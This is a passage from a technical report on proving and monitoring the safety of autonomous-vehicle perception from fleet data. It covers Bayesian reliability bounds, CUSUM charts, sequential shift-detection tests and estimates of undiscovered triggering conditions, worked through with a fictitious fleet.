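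Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. Of all the prior distributions that agree with this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If there are no failures, this worst case assigns a probability θ to the goal ε itself and the rest to a rate just above the claimed limit p. To reach a confidence c, the vehicle then needs about

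n = ln[c × (1 − θ) / ((1 − c) × θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a failure. In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is only that the vehicle is as safe as they are. With 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

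For the fictitious fleet, the goal could be 1 late track in a million encounters. The developer would then need about 83,000 reviewed encounters without a failure if it were 90 per cent confident beforehand, and about 570,000 if it were 10 per cent confident. The rule of three requires 300,000.

The reduction in required driving disappears quickly once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues examined the claim that a fleet has at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, after one death has occurred. Their conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles to support this claim, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable, requires about 1.15 billion.

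A developer can also use the method to work out how much of an old record carries over to a new city or software version. After 69 million miles without a death in the first city, a developer who is 99 per cent confident that the second is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles there. At 80 per cent confidence, the developer needs 170 million, more than in the first city. This is because the strong prior belief applied only to the first city, and the worst case assigns the remaining 20 per cent doubt to a second city where the vehicle fails to meet the claim.

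A developer would struggle to justify 90 per cent prior confidence for perception. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. The fictitious fleet's claim about timely tracks concerns the neural networks themselves, which engineers mostly cannot verify that way.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It found that assessors who tried to use such data conservatively could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A count of "perception errors" that combines missed pedestrians with detections of objects that aren't there would have the same problem.

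### A local failure in a fleet average

An average over the whole fleet can hide a severe failure in a rare condition. Suppose an update makes perception fail 100 times as often for people pushing hand carts, who account for 0.1 per cent of encounters. Their failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the fleet average becomes

0.999 × 1/100,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 = 1.099 per 100,000

The average rises by about 10 per cent, a change that would take about 330 days to detect even if people found every failure. During that time, perception would establish a track too late for about 66 people with hand carts. A developer who updates the software every few months might never collect enough data on one version to detect the change.

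The developer would detect the change much faster by counting failures involving people with hand carts separately. The fleet meets 200 such people a day, so the developer would expect two failures within 10 days at the new rate and 0.02 at the old one. Even one failure in that time would be suspicious, because the probability of at least one is 2 per cent at the old rate and 86 per cent at the new one.

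If the fleet had started at half its permitted rate, the average would have risen only to about 0.55 per 100,000. The claim about the average would still have been true, so no amount of driving could have refuted it. To protect people with hand carts, the safety case needs a claim about them.

Counting failures separately for each condition produces more false alarms, because any of the counts can trigger one. If the developer monitored 100 conditions of this size and investigated each failure, it would have about two false alarms every 10 days. Waiting for two failures in the same condition within 15 days reduces the probability of any false alarm among the 100 conditions to about 4 per cent per 15-day period, and still gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hundredfold increase in a condition's failure rate.

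The developer also has to know which condition to count and how often it occurs. If the vehicles cannot recognise hand carts, the developer may know of two failures but not the number of encounters needed to calculate a failure rate.

A broader category can help if nobody has thought of hand carts. People who push or pull something, including prams and suitcases, might make up 2 per cent of encounters. If a twentieth of these encounters involve hand carts, the failure rate in the category rises about sixfold, and the developer can detect the increase in about 18 days. A category unrelated to the true cause, such as the day of the week, doesn't have this advantage.

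An average crash rate can conceal large differences between cities. ConsumerAffairs reports that in the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that result may be due to chance. Koopman, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), criticises aggregate safety dashboards in general because they can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

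### Failures that occur together

The Poisson model assumes independent failures, but one cause can produce several. If perception misses a family of four in deep shadow, the developer counts four late tracks. Salako and Muhammad note that successive decisions by the same software may depend on one another, so independence is at best an approximation.

If all late tracks in the fictitious fleet occurred in groups of four, an average of 2 a day would mean one group every two days. The test for a doubling would then raise a false alarm in 19 per cent of periods instead of 4 per cent, and its power would fall from 79 to 66 per cent. Grouping would weaken the rule of three more. A fleet at its limit would have a 47 per cent chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a failure, and the developer would need 1.2 million encounters to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

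The usual remedy is to count each group as one incident. Detecting a doubling then takes nine baseline incidents, or 18 days instead of 4.5. The developer should still record how many people each incident affected, since missing a family is worse than missing one person. The California State Assembly briefing describes a similar provision in the state's new immobilisation reports, which must state whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer stopped at the same time, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

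Kalra and Paddock's calculation has a small problem of this kind, because several people can die in one crash. The blog Driverless Future objected that they should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, and calculated 291 million miles instead of 275 million.

Weather can affect the whole fleet at once. If the fictitious fleet expects 1 failure on a clear day and 11 on a foggy one, and one day in ten is foggy, the average is still 2 a day, but the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 1.4 to 3.3. The developer can detect this by dividing the variance of the daily counts by their average, which gives about 1 for a Poisson count and 5.5 here.

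Adding vehicles hardly reduces this scatter. Ten times as many vehicles would reduce the standard deviation from 166 to 152 per cent of the average. If fog had no effect, it would fall from 71 to 22 per cent. Counting clear and foggy days separately removes most of the problem if the vehicles record fog. If they do not record what makes some days worse, the developer has to wait for more of those days, however large the fleet is.

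## Detecting a failure rate that changes over time

The tests in the previous section compare one count with a fixed limit after a fixed amount of driving. But a fleet drives for years, and its failure rate can rise at any time. The developer has to check the counts continually to notice a rise soon after it begins. After an alarm, the developer has to find out what kind of change caused it.

### Three changes that look alike in a chart

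Suppose the number of late tracks in the fictitious fleet rises from 2 to 4 a day. The fleet may be driving in harder conditions, perception may have worsened under the same conditions, or the vehicles may only be recording a larger share of their failures. The table gives an example of each, with rates chosen to produce the same total.

| | Encounters by day | Failures | Encounters at night | Failures | Total failures |
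|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 160,000 | 0.8 | 40,000 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The fleet moves to a new city and drives more at night | 80,000 | 0.4 | 120,000 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Camera lenses wear and lose contrast in the dark | 160,000 | 0.8 | 40,000 | 3.2 | 4 |
| A software release records failures that earlier versions left out | 160,000 | 1.6 | 40,000 | 2.4 | 4 |

Drift is a change over time in the conditions a vehicle encounters or in its error rate under those conditions. Suppose a fleet's perception fails in 3 of every 100,000 encounters at night. If the fleet moves to a new city where more encounters happen at night, the overall failure rate rises even though the night rate stays the same. If the lenses become worn, the night rate might rise to 8 per 100,000 while the daytime rate stays the same.

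The software release doubles both recorded rates without any drift in the true rates. A fault that affected perception equally by day and night would produce the same figures. The developer can distinguish the two by running the old and new logging software on the same drives. Logging changes can also hide drift. If a release stopped recording half of all failures just as the true rate doubled, the recorded rate would not change.

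To separate these cases, the developer needs to know how often each condition occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a method that reduces the drives of production vehicles to simple actions, such as a lane change followed by braking, to estimate how often scenarios occur. They have not yet worked out how to represent the way features of a scenario occur together. Ratiu and colleagues expect safety engineers to use trends in SPIs to detect changes in the vehicle or its environment, but they raise the objection that nobody can guarantee in advance that this analysis will find every relevant change.

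### Why a fixed test fails when repeated daily

The simplest approach is to test each day's count separately. If a fleet averages 2 failures a day, the probability of 5 or more in one day is about 5 per cent. A developer who raised an alarm at 5 would therefore have about 19 false alarms a year if the rate stayed at 2, and about an 80 per cent chance of at least one in any month. The test would also often miss a real increase, because a fleet that averages 4 failures a day reaches 5 on only 37 per cent of days.

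Testing the total since launch every day uses more data, but each test is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate this with simulated yes-or-no results in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a standard lower confidence limit for the average, which should be wrong 10 per cent of the time. It met this target when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it as results arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10 per cent of simulations.

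A developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted false alarm probability among the looks. One scheme gives the i-th look a share proportional to 1/i². If the total is 5 per cent, the hundredth look's share is only about 1 in 330,000. Such a strict test misses many real changes. It is stricter than necessary because the correction does not account for successive looks sharing most of their data.

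### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart accumulates evidence of a higher rate and discards old evidence against it. Each day, the developer goes through these steps:

1. Add the day's failure count to yesterday's sum and subtract a reference value.
2. If the result is below zero, set it to zero.
3. If the sum reaches a set limit, raise an alarm.

The reference value depends on the normal rate, λ₀, and the higher rate that the developer wants to detect, λ₁:

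k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a rise from 2 to 4 failures a day, this is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The formula comes from the ratio of the probability of the observed counts at the higher rate to their probability at the lower rate. Each failure doubles this ratio, and each day divides it by e², or about 7.4, because the expected daily count is 2 higher at the higher rate. It takes about 2.9 failures a day to offset this division, so only days with 3 or more failures raise the sum.

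In the following invented series, the true rate rises from 2 to 4 on day 6, and the limit is 7.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 11, the sixth day at the higher rate. No single day's count proves that the rate changed, since even at the old rate the fleet would have 6 or more failures on about six days a year. But when the sum is 7, the counts since it was last zero are 2⁷, or 128, times as probable at 4 failures a day as at 2.

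Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a good record from delaying the alarm. Without the reset, 100 days at the normal rate would bring the sum to about −90, and if the failure rate then doubled, the sum would take about 80 days to return to zero.

The limit determines how the developer trades delay against false alarms. These approximate averages assume independent failures:

| Limit | Time between false alarms at 2 failures a day | Delay after a rise to 4 a day |
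|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 days | 5 days |
| 7 | 800 days | 7 days |
| 10 | 18 years | 10 days |

Raising the limit by 1 roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds only about 0.9 days to the delay. The chart is slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. With a limit of 7, it would take about three weeks to detect a rise to 3 failures a day, because the sum would grow by only about 0.1 a day on average.

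Weather can also trigger the alarm. In the earlier example of a fleet with 1 failure on each clear day and 11 on each foggy day, a single foggy day would add 8.1 to the sum, pushing it past the limit of 7. The developer would need separate charts for clear and foggy days, each with its own normal rate.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

For a CUSUM chart, the developer has to specify the error rates before and after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a test that requires neither. From labelled data collected before deployment, the developer calculates an upper confidence limit for the original error rate. During deployment, the developer repeatedly calculates a lower confidence limit for the new error rate, using a method that remains valid however often the limit is recalculated. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.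 The probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

The method needs true labels for some of the new data, but these labels may arrive late. It also assumes that the observations are independent and that the error measure has a fixed minimum and maximum. It makes no assumption about how conditions change.

Such a test can also work like a CUSUM chart if the developer starts a new test every day and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. If each test has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is at least 100 days.

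Without these restarts, a long good record slows detection, because under changing conditions the test monitors the average error rate since deployment. Suppose the fictitious fleet has 2 failures a day for 300 days and then 4 a day, and the developer tolerates an average of 2.5. Even if the developer knew the true rates, the average would take 100 days after the increase to reach 2.5.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead. Their test resembles a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the error rate is above its limit. After each observation, the stake is multiplied by

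1 + λ × (z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the permitted error rate and λ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 10 per cent and a bet of 2, an error multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a correct result multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is within the limit, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent. At an error rate of 30 per cent, it would typically reach 10 after about 15 observations.

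The stake shrinks while performance is good, so changes that come late take longer to detect. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by using only recent observations, but this raises the risk of false alarms. They tested the method on a stream of images in which the share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps, and on satellite images from later years than the training data. Both experiments used true labels. On the satellite images, their method had the shortest delays among those with a false alarm guarantee. A simple running average often raised an alarm too early.

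*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger increases in error with a shorter expected delay.

These tests are less useful for late tracks than for common errors, such as the misplaced pedestrians that occurred in about 5 per cent of encounters in an earlier example. In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled examples to estimate the original error rate, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A thousand encounters from the fictitious fleet would almost certainly contain no late track. By the rule of three, they would then show only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which is 300 times the limit in the safety case.

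### Changed inputs and changed errors

Without labels, a developer can still monitor the inputs, such as the brightness of images or the mix of detected objects, but a change in inputs need not change the error rate. If the fleet moves to a city where more people wear bright coats, its images will look different, but perception may work just as well or better. The error rate can also rise when the average image hardly changes, for example if a few people use an unfamiliar kind of hand cart.

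Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this difference on handwritten digits that they blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzag lines. They fed the images to a small neural network in batches of 50 and tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although a person would probably find shifting the least disturbing change. In another experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to small colour photographs. The network gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the densest fog consistently made these sets omit the true label too often.

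*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a way to detect a change in the mix of classes from unlabeled data, assuming that the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a fleet might meet more cyclists who look the same as before. Whether such a change does harm depends on which classes the software handles badly. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, changing the mix could raise or lower the error rate.

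### Tests without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues try to detect harmful changes from unlabelled data. They train a second model to predict the original model's errors. This second model only has to rank most large errors above small ones. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold above which its prediction usually indicates a large error. After deployment, they monitor the share of observations whose predicted error exceeds the threshold and raise an alarm when that share has clearly grown.

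The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged observations make up no larger a share of the data, on average since deployment, than they did before. This would be hard to defend for the fictitious fleet, because with its earlier proxy, a doubling of late tracks would add one real alarm a day, while a 1 per cent rise in false alarms, perhaps because of rain, would add two false ones.

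Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of data:

- **Portraits:** An image classifier performed badly on men with blond hair, and from about observation 4,990 the researchers showed it many more of them. The method raised an alarm only slightly later than a version with access to the true errors, while a simpler method that averaged the predicted errors took much longer.
- **Four tabular datasets:** The researchers left parts of the data out of training and gradually reintroduced them, producing more than 7,000 artificial changes. The method detected 83 per cent of harmful changes, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors gave 67 and 41 per cent.
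- **American census data:** Models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 received data from other states and later years. The change began at observation 3,300, and the average detection time was observation 3,727, a delay of 427. The method detected only 48 per cent of harmful changes, although just 2 per cent of its alarms were false.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to models that keep adjusting themselves to new data in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. They use the model's own uncertainty in place of a second model and calibrate it on 1,000 labelled examples. Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues because it allows more wrong flags if missed errors offset them. When they gradually added noise to images, the weaker assumption held for the ordinary classification error, but the stronger one failed. In a test with strong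 noise from the start, their method raised an alarm within 25 steps.

Schirmer and colleagues' assumption failed persistently in one case, when a model that did not adjust itself received very noisy images. This matters for a fleet whose perception software stays fixed between releases. They also acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, and that checking the assumption requires labels.

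A few labels can remove the need for such an assumption. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting machine labels with human ones. In an experiment, they monitored a fixed model using 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step, and gradually added noise. The error rate crossed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for labels alone. The label-free method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the experiment.

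In a second experiment, a language model received harder questions from step 200. Its error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and adding machine-labelled data brought the alarm forward from step 530 to about step 500. Better machine labels shortened the delay further. In both experiments, the unlabelled data shortened the delay by between an eighth and a fifth, a useful but modest gain. Zhang and colleagues accepted a false alarm probability of up to 25 per cent in their standard setting, and accepting a lower one would lengthen the delays. For failures as rare as late tracks, the machine labels might not help.

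### Many indicators at once

A safety case may need hundreds of indicators for different sensors, road users and conditions. If a developer runs 200 charts and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, they will produce two false alarms a day on average. If the charts are independent, only about one day in seven will pass without a false alarm. Engineers who have to investigate 730 false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously.

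Tests that stay valid however often the data are checked do not by themselves account for running many tests in parallel. Timans and colleagues monitor many settings of a model at once, and they note that their guarantee holds for each setting over time but not for all settings together.

With CUSUM charts, the developer can raise the limits to reduce false alarms. If each of the 200 charts has a normal rate of 2 failures a day and a limit of 10, the charts will together produce about one false alarm a month. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate on any chart then takes 10 days instead of 7. Detection takes much longer when failures are rarer. At a normal rate of 0.1 failures a day, detecting a doubling takes about 20 times as long, or more than six months.

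The developer can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) describes a way to do this for many data streams without assuming they are independent. Perception indicators are rarely independent, since fog can affect the charts for cameras, lidar and broken tracks at the same time. Engineers should therefore check whether simultaneous alarms have a common cause before they investigate each one separately.

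### Evidence that a software release makes obsolete

SPI data apply to only one software version, so frequent releases leave less data for each version. If the fictitious fleet receives a new version every four weeks, each version accumulates about 56 failures at the permitted rate. By the formula in the previous section, the smallest increase this can detect is about 36 per cent. With weekly releases, each version accumulates about 14 failures, and the smallest increase detectable with the same power is about 78 per cent.

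Small deteriorations can therefore accumulate unnoticed. If each four-weekly release raised the failure rate by 5 per cent, the rate would nearly double within a year, but no version would differ detectably from the one before it. The developer should compare each version with the fixed limit in the safety case and also keep one chart running across releases. Resetting the chart to zero at each release would discard evidence of any problem that the release had not fixed.

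Releasing a new version to half of the fleet first makes it easier to identify the cause of a change. Both halves drive in the same weather, so a difference between them probably comes from the software if the developer assigns vehicles at random. But each half has only about one failure a day, and at that rate detecting a doubling takes about 18 days, which is too long for a developer who releases a version every two weeks.

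Some evidence remains useful after a software release. The frequency of fog or of wheelchair users depends on the streets, not the software, so the developer can keep these estimates if the new version recognises the conditions equally well. The developer can reuse the failure rates under each condition only if they can justify that the new version is no worse. The conservative Bayesian method by Zhao and colleagues can include partial confidence that the new version is no worse.

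The developer can get some of the missing evidence by running both versions on the same stored sensor recordings. People then review only the encounters in which one version establishes a track in time and the other does not. If the versions differ in 300 of 2 million encounters, the review takes five hours at one minute each. Reviewers do not have to find failures common to both versions, because these do not affect the difference between the failure rates. The recordings have to be a representative sample. If they included only the old version's failures, the developer could see which of them the new version has fixed, but not which new failures it has introduced.

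The developer also has to remeasure the sensitivity of the proxies. If broken tracks reveal a smaller share of late tracks under a new tracker, using the old sensitivity would underestimate the new version's failure rate.

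## Whether field monitoring can find unknown triggering conditions

A chart can show that late tracks have doubled, but engineers cannot repair the software until they know which circumstance causes the failures. For conditions that nobody has tested (area 3 in ISO 21448), the developer does not know what to count. Fleet data can reveal such a condition if some of the failures it causes leave evidence that a person can trace back to it.

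### From an odd event to a new test

Suppose perception in the fictitious fleet often fails to detect people carrying large mirrors. The mirror deflects laser pulses and radar waves away from the vehicle, and in the camera image it shows a piece of the street. None of the developer's datasets contains such a person. The condition has to pass through six steps before it becomes a test, and it can get lost at each of them:

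1. Record the event. One vehicle loses a track when a pedestrian turns the mirror towards it, and it stores the sensor data. A vehicle that never opened a track has no event to store.
2. Select it for upload. The fleet records far more than it can send, so software decides which events matter. It may discard this one because the vehicle did not brake.
3. Review it. A reviewer may mark the broken track as an ordinary occlusion and move on.
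4. Trace it to a cause. Engineers may blame the low sun that happened to shine on the mirror.
5. Generalise it into a condition. "Large mirrors" would leave out polished steel sheets, while "people carrying things" would include thousands of harmless encounters.
6. Add it to the tests. The developer needs more than one recording, and has to stage or simulate the rest.

Published datasets show how much the selection step can exclude. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, used an AI model to score 30-second clips from front cameras. The scoring instructions reserve high scores for clips in which something unusual clearly changed the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake or wait. This filter suits a dataset about driving decisions, but a fleet operator who used it would discard the clip of a vehicle driving at constant speed past the person with the mirror.

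In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger collection, 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, for rare scenarios. Automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, which left roughly 0.03 per cent of the driving. The rules rely on software-generated labels for objects, tracks and predicted movements. If that software also missed the person with the mirror, no rule about pedestrians could select the clip. The dataset has a category for scenes that people picked by hand, but somebody has to notice those scenes first.

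Random losses only delay discovery. If each of the six steps kept 70 per cent of the relevant events, about 12 per cent would get through all six, and a condition that caused 50 failures a year would still reach the tests about six times a year. A filter that removes every event of one kind prevents those events from being discovered, however much the vehicles drive.

Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining on a newly found case may not fix the problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's vehicles learn to stop for school buses. He suspects the problem lies in end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving, but he calls this speculation. He also describes cases that are hard to generalise because every part of them is ordinary. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much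 like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, but the vehicle should drive on after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second.

### The surprise arrival rate

Koopman's surprise arrival rate measures how often incidents reveal a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operational design domain. Engineers have to analyse each incident to decide whether it counts. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, he distinguishes this rate from a disengagement count, which includes takeovers for any reason.

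In the Munich field test, for instance, the three hardware failures and the six unnecessary takeovers would not be surprises. The eight objects the software lost would be surprises only if the team did not already know that its detector failed in those circumstances. Many surprises also involve no takeover. A vehicle that slows down for no apparent reason and then continues may have met something nobody anticipated, so Koopman wants developers to investigate unexpected behaviour even when it seems harmless.

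Like other failure counts, the rate at which monitoring finds new triggering conditions can rise because the software got worse or because the driving environment changed. A falling rate suggests a more mature product only if the developer keeps looking equally hard, so developers should report the hours of review with the rate.

### How many types are still missing

The arrival rate does not distinguish between the tenth mirror and the first steel sheet. An estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing does:

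share of new types among the next surprises ≈ types seen exactly once / surprises logged

If 60 of 500 logged surprises are of types seen only once, the next surprise has about a 12 per cent chance of being of a new type. A surprise picked at random from the log has a 60 in 500 chance of being of a type that does not appear among the other 499. The next surprise on the road is in almost the same position relative to the full log.

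*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. For 500 surprises, the typical error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so if the estimate is 12 per cent, the true share could easily be 6 or 18 per cent. At 12 per cent, a fleet that logs five surprises a day would see about 0.6 a day of new types, and these would remain even if every known type were fixed perfectly.

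The calculation assumes that surprises occur independently and that the future resembles the logged period. Fifty people wearing the same costume at one festival would violate the first assumption. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) gives reasons to doubt the second, since any software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience.

Reviewers also have to sort surprises into types consistently. If they count mirrors and steel sheets as separate types, more types will have been seen only once, and the estimate will rise. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no objective definition that separates known from unknown scenarios. One practical option discussed in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not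 have prevented it. Under this rule, a steel sheet is a new type only if the fix for mirrors does not work for it.

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that the next test will show a new type of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer recalculates it. They tested it on simulated data and on records of AI coding assistants, not on vehicles, and someone must still recognise each failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to conditions that have appeared fewer times than a chosen minimum, which helps because a single recording of a mirror is hardly enough to retrain a detector.

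Refining the formula cannot account for surprises that never enter the log. The 12 per cent covers only the kinds of surprise that the fleet can detect.

### Why the supply may not run out

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical worlds in which a vehicle encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and the developer tests for a billion miles. The expected number of surprise types seen once follows from the Poisson distribution.

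| | 100 types, each once per 100 million miles | 100,000 types, each once per 100 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types found | 100 | about 995 |
| Types seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing share of new types | about 0% | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type found | practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

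The second world has a heavy tail: much of the total risk comes from a huge number of very rare types. A billion miles of testing and almost a thousand successful fixes improve safety there by 1 per cent. The surprise arrival rate during the test is the same in both worlds, but the Good–Turing estimate differs.

Nobody has shown whether triggering conditions on real roads have a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after the heavy tail. In his more recent essay, he expects one and writes that companies have realised there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds that a developer only has to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

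A dataset can cover all the common scenario categories and still miss rare triggering conditions. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how large a dataset must be to include, with a chosen confidence, every category above a given frequency. The 100,000 types of surprise in Koopman's second world could all fall below that frequency and still together cause one surprise every million miles.

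Field monitoring is more useful when fixes generalise beyond the observed cases. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends using observed cases to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situations, though it says a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the 100,000 types belonged to 2,000 families of 50, and fixing one type also fixed the rest of its family. The billion test miles would then reveal about 790 families, and the fixes would remove 39 per cent of surprises instead of 1 per cent. Generalising from "mirrors" to "large reflective surfaces" can therefore remove more surprises than a great deal of extra driving.

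### Scenes that known conditions do not explain

Engineers could find new conditions faster if they saw only the failures that familiar conditions do not explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, select such scenes with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities. The method works as follows:

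1. Experts draw the known conditions and connect them to missed objects. In the lidar case study, the probability of a miss depends on whether something hides the object, whether it is partly outside the field of view, and on reflections. Weather acts through the road surface and the light.
2. The network learns from labelled data how often the lidar software missed objects under each combination of conditions.
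3. For each object in the test data, the method calculates what share of the training objects had an equally improbable or less probable outcome. Below 5 per cent, it treats the object as unusual.
4. It flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of the objects in it are unusual. In a scene with fewer than 20 objects, one is enough.
5. Experts examine the flagged scenes and suggest conditions that the network lacks.
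6. They add a suggested condition and repeat the test. If the method now flags fewer scenes, the condition probably explains some of the misses.

A car with four lidars on its roof recorded the data, mostly on European highways. The method flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. Experts looked at 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and found a possible new triggering condition in 33 of them. They most often suggested traffic density and vehicle dimensions, and in five cases cars loaded on a trailer. Eight of their explanations were labelling errors rather than road conditions.

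Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent, and the experts accepted it. Adding the distinction between highway and city reduced the number by only 4 per cent, which they considered inconclusive because 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29 per cent, so they rejected it.

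The procedure can find conditions that nobody put into the network, and it lets experts test their guesses. The result here was modest, since many engineers would have suspected dense traffic anyway. The more unusual suggestion, cars on trailers, remained untested because the data had no labels for it. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that their test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, and that traffic density might be a proxy for some other factor.

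A fleet developer would face a further obstacle, because the method requires knowing which objects the software missed. The developer could therefore use it to sort encounters that people have already reviewed. If the software had missed a pedestrian in good light with nothing in the way, that encounter would stand out, and an expert would then see the mirror.

### Low confidence and unfamiliar input

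Detectors can also give a signal before anyone has labelled the data. The simplest signal is low confidence. Robotaxis already use it to trigger requests for remote assistance, for example when the system cannot determine whether a traffic light is red, and developers can study the situation behind each request. But Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the situations it has not learned.

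An unfamiliar-input detector measures how much an image, or a network's internal response to it, differs from the training data. It doesn't need a second sensor or a change between frames, so it could in principle react to a mirror in a single image. Early results depended heavily on the network. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested methods for distinguishing small photographs from random noise. One method worked almost perfectly with one network, but with another it usually rated the noise as more familiar than the photographs.

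Unfamiliarity predicts errors only moderately well on driving data. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict the frames in which software that maps the surrounding lanes had an average lane error above half a metre. They measured success as the probability that a random bad frame receives a higher score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three unfamiliarity scores reached between 0.636 and 0.729. A monitor that used only features of the finished map, such as lane length and confidence, reached 0.825. The test left out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, so the figures do not cover complete misses.

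Complete misses are the harder problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods score only the boxes a detector has drawn, so they have nothing to score when the detector treats an unknown object as background. They tested one such method, VOS, on a benchmark with 557 unusual road obstacles, and it found 16 (2.9 per cent). An ordinary detector found 142 when any box around the obstacle counted.

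Ilyas and colleagues then used an image generator to place strange objects in street scenes and trained a detector to recognise them as a separate class. On one benchmark, the detector found 474 of 557 obstacles (85.2 per cent), with 471 false positives. On a second, it missed 683 of 1,928 objects. This training works less well when the artificial objects do not resemble the real ones, so the developer again has to guess what unknown objects might look like.

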